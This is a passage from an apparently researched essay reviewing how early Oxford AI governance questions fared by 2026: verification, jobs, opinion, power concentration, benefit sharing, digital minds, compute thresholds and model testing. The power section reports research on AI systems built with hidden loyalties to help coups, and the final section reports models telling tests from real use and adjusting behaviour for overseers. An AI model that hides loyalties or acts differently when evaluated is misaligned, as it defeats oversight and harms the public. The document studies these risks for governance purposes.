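| Who should decide whether to publish a powerful model? | Oxford and security researchers | Still open | Developers mostly decide for themselves. |
| Should a government agency approve AI before sale? | Legal scholars | Built into institutions, in a weaker form | The EU can order a recall but does not license general-purpose models. |
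| Can Europeans demand an explanation of an automated decision? | Legal scholars | Answered | The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that they can. |
| Should robots be legal persons who pay for the damage they cause? | European Parliament | Faded | EU law makes manufacturers liable instead. |
| How could countries verify an agreement on AI? | Oxford researchers | Still open | Detailed designs exist, but no working system does. |
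| Will AI displace workers? | All groups | Built into institutions | Official records track it, and show little overall effect so far. |
| Could AI become an election issue? | Oxford researchers | Answered | It did in the American midterms of 2026. |
| Will AI concentrate power? | Oxford researchers | Still open | Researchers have described how it might, but nobody regularly measures it. |
| Who will share in the benefits? | Oxford researchers | Still open | Companies' promises are voluntary and easy to change. |
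| Can people wrong a digital mind? | Oxford researchers | Still open | A small research field exists, without an accepted test. |

Six of the fourteen questions meet both conditions, though a different selection would give a different count. The questions that became part of institutions mostly concern things that one government or research group can observe without anyone else's permission. Answering most of the questions that remain open would require rivals to trust each other or powerful people to give something up.

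### Verifying agreements

In 2018 Dafoe hoped that technology might help countries make promises to one another when no court could enforce them. One of his ideas was a contract with an AI judge and penalties written into the software. For example, two countries could each deposit $10 billion, which the software would pay to the other country if it found a violation. Both countries would first have to trust the judge, and it would still need reliable information about what was happening in each country's data centers.

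Later researchers concentrated on that information. In 2025 Mauricio Baker, Miles Brundage and three colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through programs that protect whistleblowers.

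Several imperfect methods can work well together. If each of six methods had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violation would escape all six about 1.6 percent of the time. In practice, the failures would be related, because a government that can tamper with its chips can probably also intimidate its engineers.

Baker and colleagues concluded that countries could eventually verify compliance with such rules, but that some of the technology did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested. They also warned that monitoring could itself help someone abuse or concentrate power. The question is still open, but it is much better defined than in 2018, when Dafoe could only hope for "creative technical possibilities". The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 does not provide that verification, since each government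 would report only what it chose to.

### Job displacement

Dafoe expected AI to displace middle-class workers and to move income from wages to the owners of capital. The second change increases inequality even if everyone keeps a job, because capital is in fewer hands. Suppose the richest tenth of a population receives 30 percent of all wages and 70 percent of all income from capital:

1. If wages make up 60 percent of national income, the richest tenth receives 18 percent of national income as wages and 28 percent from capital, or 46 percent in total.
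2. If wages fall to 40 percent of national income, the same people receive 12 percent as wages and 42 percent from capital, or 54 percent in total.

The forecasts of job losses that Dafoe cited differed widely. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation, while an OECD paper put the share in rich countries at 14 percent. Much of the difference arose because Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations, while the OECD paper allowed for the different tasks that people with the same job title do. Dafoe also cited a finding that American electoral districts more exposed to automation gave more support to Donald Trump in 2016, which suggested that automation could change politics long before it caused mass unemployment.

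So far the losses are smaller than either forecast might suggest, though neither gave a date. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on either two years after ChatGPT appeared, and could rule out average changes of more than about 2 percent. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 likewise found no effect on overall employment, but found signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

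Those findings are compatible. If young people in exposed jobs make up 2 percent of a workforce and 15 percent of them lose their jobs, total employment falls by only 0.3 percent, which is easy to miss in national figures. The Danish records also cover a period before AI systems could work unaided for an hour or more, so they provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026.

The question of job displacement has lasted because governments already collect the data needed to study it. There has been much less progress on what should replace lost wages. Governments still rely mainly on unemployment insurance and retraining schemes that are older than modern AI, and international tax competition, which Dafoe feared, would make more generous programs harder to fund.

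### Public opinion

Dafoe's 2018 agenda cited bans on nuclear energy and genetically modified crops as evidence that the public can stop a technology that experts support. He asked which groups would object to AI, what event might mobilize them, and whether regulating AI or taxing AI companies would become a campaign issue. He thought AlphaGo's victory was the closest thing so far to a Sputnik moment, but mostly in countries where people play Go.

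The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a better candidate. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited:

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 percent |
| December 2022 | 38 percent |
| August 2023 | 52 percent |
| June 2025 | 50 percent |

The 14-point increase came within nine months of ChatGPT's release, and concern then stayed at about the same level. The timing is good evidence that the new chatbots and the publicity around them changed opinion, though the question doesn't show which of AI's effects worried people. Americans already favored caution before chatbots were common. In a 2018 survey by Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, 82 percent agreed that robots and AI need careful management.

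The exit poll from the 2026 American midterms answers Dafoe's question about campaigns, but does not show what voters want done. It also counts against his view that domestic politics is less relevant if artificial general intelligence is less than ten years away. He presumably thought opinion would have too little time to matter, but American opinion changed within months, and AI influenced a national election eight years after he wrote. People who expect advanced AI soon therefore have no good reason to leave public opinion out of their plans.

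### Concentration of power

In 2018 researchers worried about power concentrating in both companies and governments. Dafoe saw AI as a source of global near-monopolies, citing Google in search, Facebook in social networks and Amazon in online shopping. The market for language models has not followed that pattern so far. Several American companies compete at the frontier, and Chinese developers publish models of similar ability. But only a small number of companies can afford to compete, and most of them depend on the same few chip makers.

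Bostrom and colleagues considered whether people could protect themselves by spreading their investments so that they owned part of whichever company succeeded. They saw several obstacles. Outsiders often can't buy shares in a private company. A country that depends on one industry can't quickly build up others. By the time the value of a new technology is obvious, early owners may have taken most of the gains. And someone who bets everything on one risky project may overtake even the most careful investor, so wealth could become concentrated in new hands even if nobody breaks the law.

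Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave the political danger a more exact form in 2025, in a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Hadshar had also helped with the 2018 agenda. Davidson and colleagues extended Dafoe's argument about soldiers to everyone whose cooperation a ruler needs, including officials, analysts and engineers, and they identified three dangers:

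- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
- Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then rely on, such as military software.
- A few people inside an AI company or a government could have sole access to abilities such as advanced hacking or strategic planning.

They recommended that developers prevent their systems from assisting coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to their most powerful abilities. Their argument is strongest on hidden loyalties, because one change to an AI system can affect millions of copies, while a plotter has to recruit people one by one. It is weaker on timing, because it depends on AI that can do most of the work of a government or an army.

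Experts on AI risk already rank centralized power among their main concerns, but existing rules mostly address other dangers. For example, a model that secretly served its company's chief executive might pass the internal controls in the White House accord, because it would behave as he intended.

### Sharing the benefits

The early Oxford writing on benefits was unusually specific about amounts. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a country so rich that 0.1 percent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. They gave several reasons to ensure that such a country gives at least that much. One was an argument from moral uncertainty, that leaders who see even a small chance that they owe strangers something should pay if it costs them almost nothing.

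This does not show that rich countries will pay. In 2025 the United States closed its main foreign aid agency while its economy was growing. Greater wealth makes aid easier to afford, but someone still has to choose to give it every year unless an institution makes the commitment binding.

OpenAI once had something close to such a commitment. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and any excess would go to its nonprofit parent. It removed its limits on returns in October 2025, when it reorganized and its nonprofit foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth roughly $130 billion. That would be an enormous charitable fund, but it comes to about $16 per person worldwide. The foundation also chooses what to support, so the girl in Azerbaijan from the desiderata paper has no claim on it.

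The episode supports Dafoe's view that companies accept such promises most easily while the stakes are low. It also shows that those promises may not last, because OpenAI changed the terms when far more money was involved. Research has meanwhile expanded beyond sharing money. In 2025 Claire Dennis and colleagues, several of them at GovAI, compared it with sharing access to AI systems and sharing the inputs needed to build them, such as computing power. Access could help poorer countries sooner, since there may never be a windfall to divide. But a company or government that provides access can withdraw it, and a country that relies on a foreign model to run its hospitals or tax office would have little protection if that happened.

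### The moral status of digital minds

Bostrom and colleagues wanted policymakers to prevent the mistreatment of sentient software, but recognized that mistreatment would be hard to define. A sophisticated digital mind might have interests in survival, dignity, knowledge or political participation as well as in avoiding pain. But designers might also be able to build a system that was as intelligent as a person and had no interest in being free. Comparing it to a human slave would then misjudge what it wanted, though a critic could reply that building a willing servant is itself wrong.

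In 2018 the moral status of AI systems was the least conventional of the questions discussed here, but a small research field has since formed around it. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Long had worked at FHI, so this question too returned partly through the same institution.

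Researchers have also tried to make assessment less arbitrary. Patrick Butlin, Long and colleagues identified the features a conscious system should have according to each of several scientific theories of consciousness. According to one theory, for example, a mind needs a shared "workspace" where its specialized parts exchange information. An assessor can look for such features in a system's design instead of asking it how it feels. In 2023 they judged that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. They published a revised account of the method in 2025. Its main limitation is that the theories conflict, and all of them rest on the assumption that a computer program could be conscious if it performed the right operations.

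Bostrom and colleagues worried that a digital mind might suffer without being able to say so. Language models raise the opposite problem. A chatbot can describe suffering fluently, but it learned to do so from human writing and could produce the same words whether or not it felt anything. People might still overlook a real mind, but now they might also see one where none exists.

In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution, while stating that it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 had moved in the other direction, passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Neither approach depends on evidence about whether a system can suffer. Anthropic's measure has little downside if the models feel nothing, and the state laws apply without any assessment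 of a system's mind.

### Language models as the main route

None of the early authors expected language models to become the main route to advanced AI, though they did write about language. Dafoe mentioned its use in building datasets, in helping AI explain itself, and in translation that could help people organize across borders. He also mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users to make offensive statements. But he treated language as one ability among many, alongside recognizing images and playing games.

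He also cited Winograd schemas, a test that AI could not yet pass. Each schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" means the trophy. By 2019, language models could answer about 90 percent of a standard set of these questions correctly.

Dafoe described the general possibility that language models later made real, but he did not identify them as the technology that would make it urgent. He reported that many thinkers believed in some common factor behind "few-shot" learning, which means learning a task from only a few examples, and expected a system with that ability to master new subjects quickly. In 2020 OpenAI titled its paper on GPT-3 "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners".

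The order in which narrow systems would arrive has faded as a question because one model can now write software, argue and translate. A researcher in 2018 could sensibly ask whether AI for hacking would come before AI for persuasion, but it is now more useful to ask how good a model is at each. *Advanced AI governance* lists ten proposed routes to advanced AI, including simulated brains, robots that learn through a body, and programs that evolve. It reports that in recent years researchers have paid the most sustained attention to scaling up existing methods with more data and computing power. The question of order could return if that approach stalls and specialized systems overtake general ones.

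### Computing power as a lever

Early authors were already considering computing power. Dafoe treated it mainly as an input to measure, but he also asked how a state might close off "assets (like compute)". The security researchers who met in Oxford in 2017 went further and discussed chips that would prevent a trained model from being copied unless the original was deleted first. In the report that followed, they asked whether anyone could monitor the world's computing hardware as inspectors monitor nuclear material. They also asked whether video game consoles should count, and whether a public register might encourage countries to compete for the most hardware.

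What they lacked was a worked-out case for making hardware the center of regulation. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues provided one in 2024. They argued that hardware has four advantages for regulators over data and algorithms:

- Large data centers are hard to hide.
- A seller can refuse to supply chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public.
- Regulators can count chips and calculations.
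- Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations shows why regulating AI by training compute is practical. A leading chip of the early 2020s could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might achieve 40 percent of that in real training. A developer would then need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days to reach the threshold. Few organizations own that many, so a regulator can focus on those few and leave most programmers alone.

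The argument has influenced later work, but again partly through familiar people. Brundage, Avin and Belfield, who helped write the report on malicious uses, also co-wrote this paper. The idea's use in European and Californian law and in American export controls is better evidence that it lasted. Its long-term value is less certain. Gains in training efficiency already make a training threshold a rough guide, and newer systems can also improve their answers by doing more calculation after training, which the threshold does not count. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of dangerous systems unless legislators or regulators revise it.

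### Testing models before release

The early texts also discussed testing. Scherer and Tutt built their proposals around it, and the security researchers recommended that teams attack their own organization's AI to find its weaknesses. Dafoe listed time for evaluation among the inputs to safety. None of them described today's arrangement, in which specialists inside and outside government examine the same general-purpose model for many dangers, such as the ability to help build a weapon or to work for hours without supervision.

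That arrangement developed quickly once a single model could do so many things. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. It and an American counterpart have tested leading models before release, with the developers' permission. The need for permission is a serious weakness, because a company can refuse or limit access to the model it has most reason to hide.

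Dafoe's 2018 agenda listed as one of the main insights of AI safety research that tests may not be enough, because a capable system could understand how its overseers judge it and adjust its behavior to match. According to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. By then, governments had built institutions around testing, although researchers had described its main weakness before those institutions existed.
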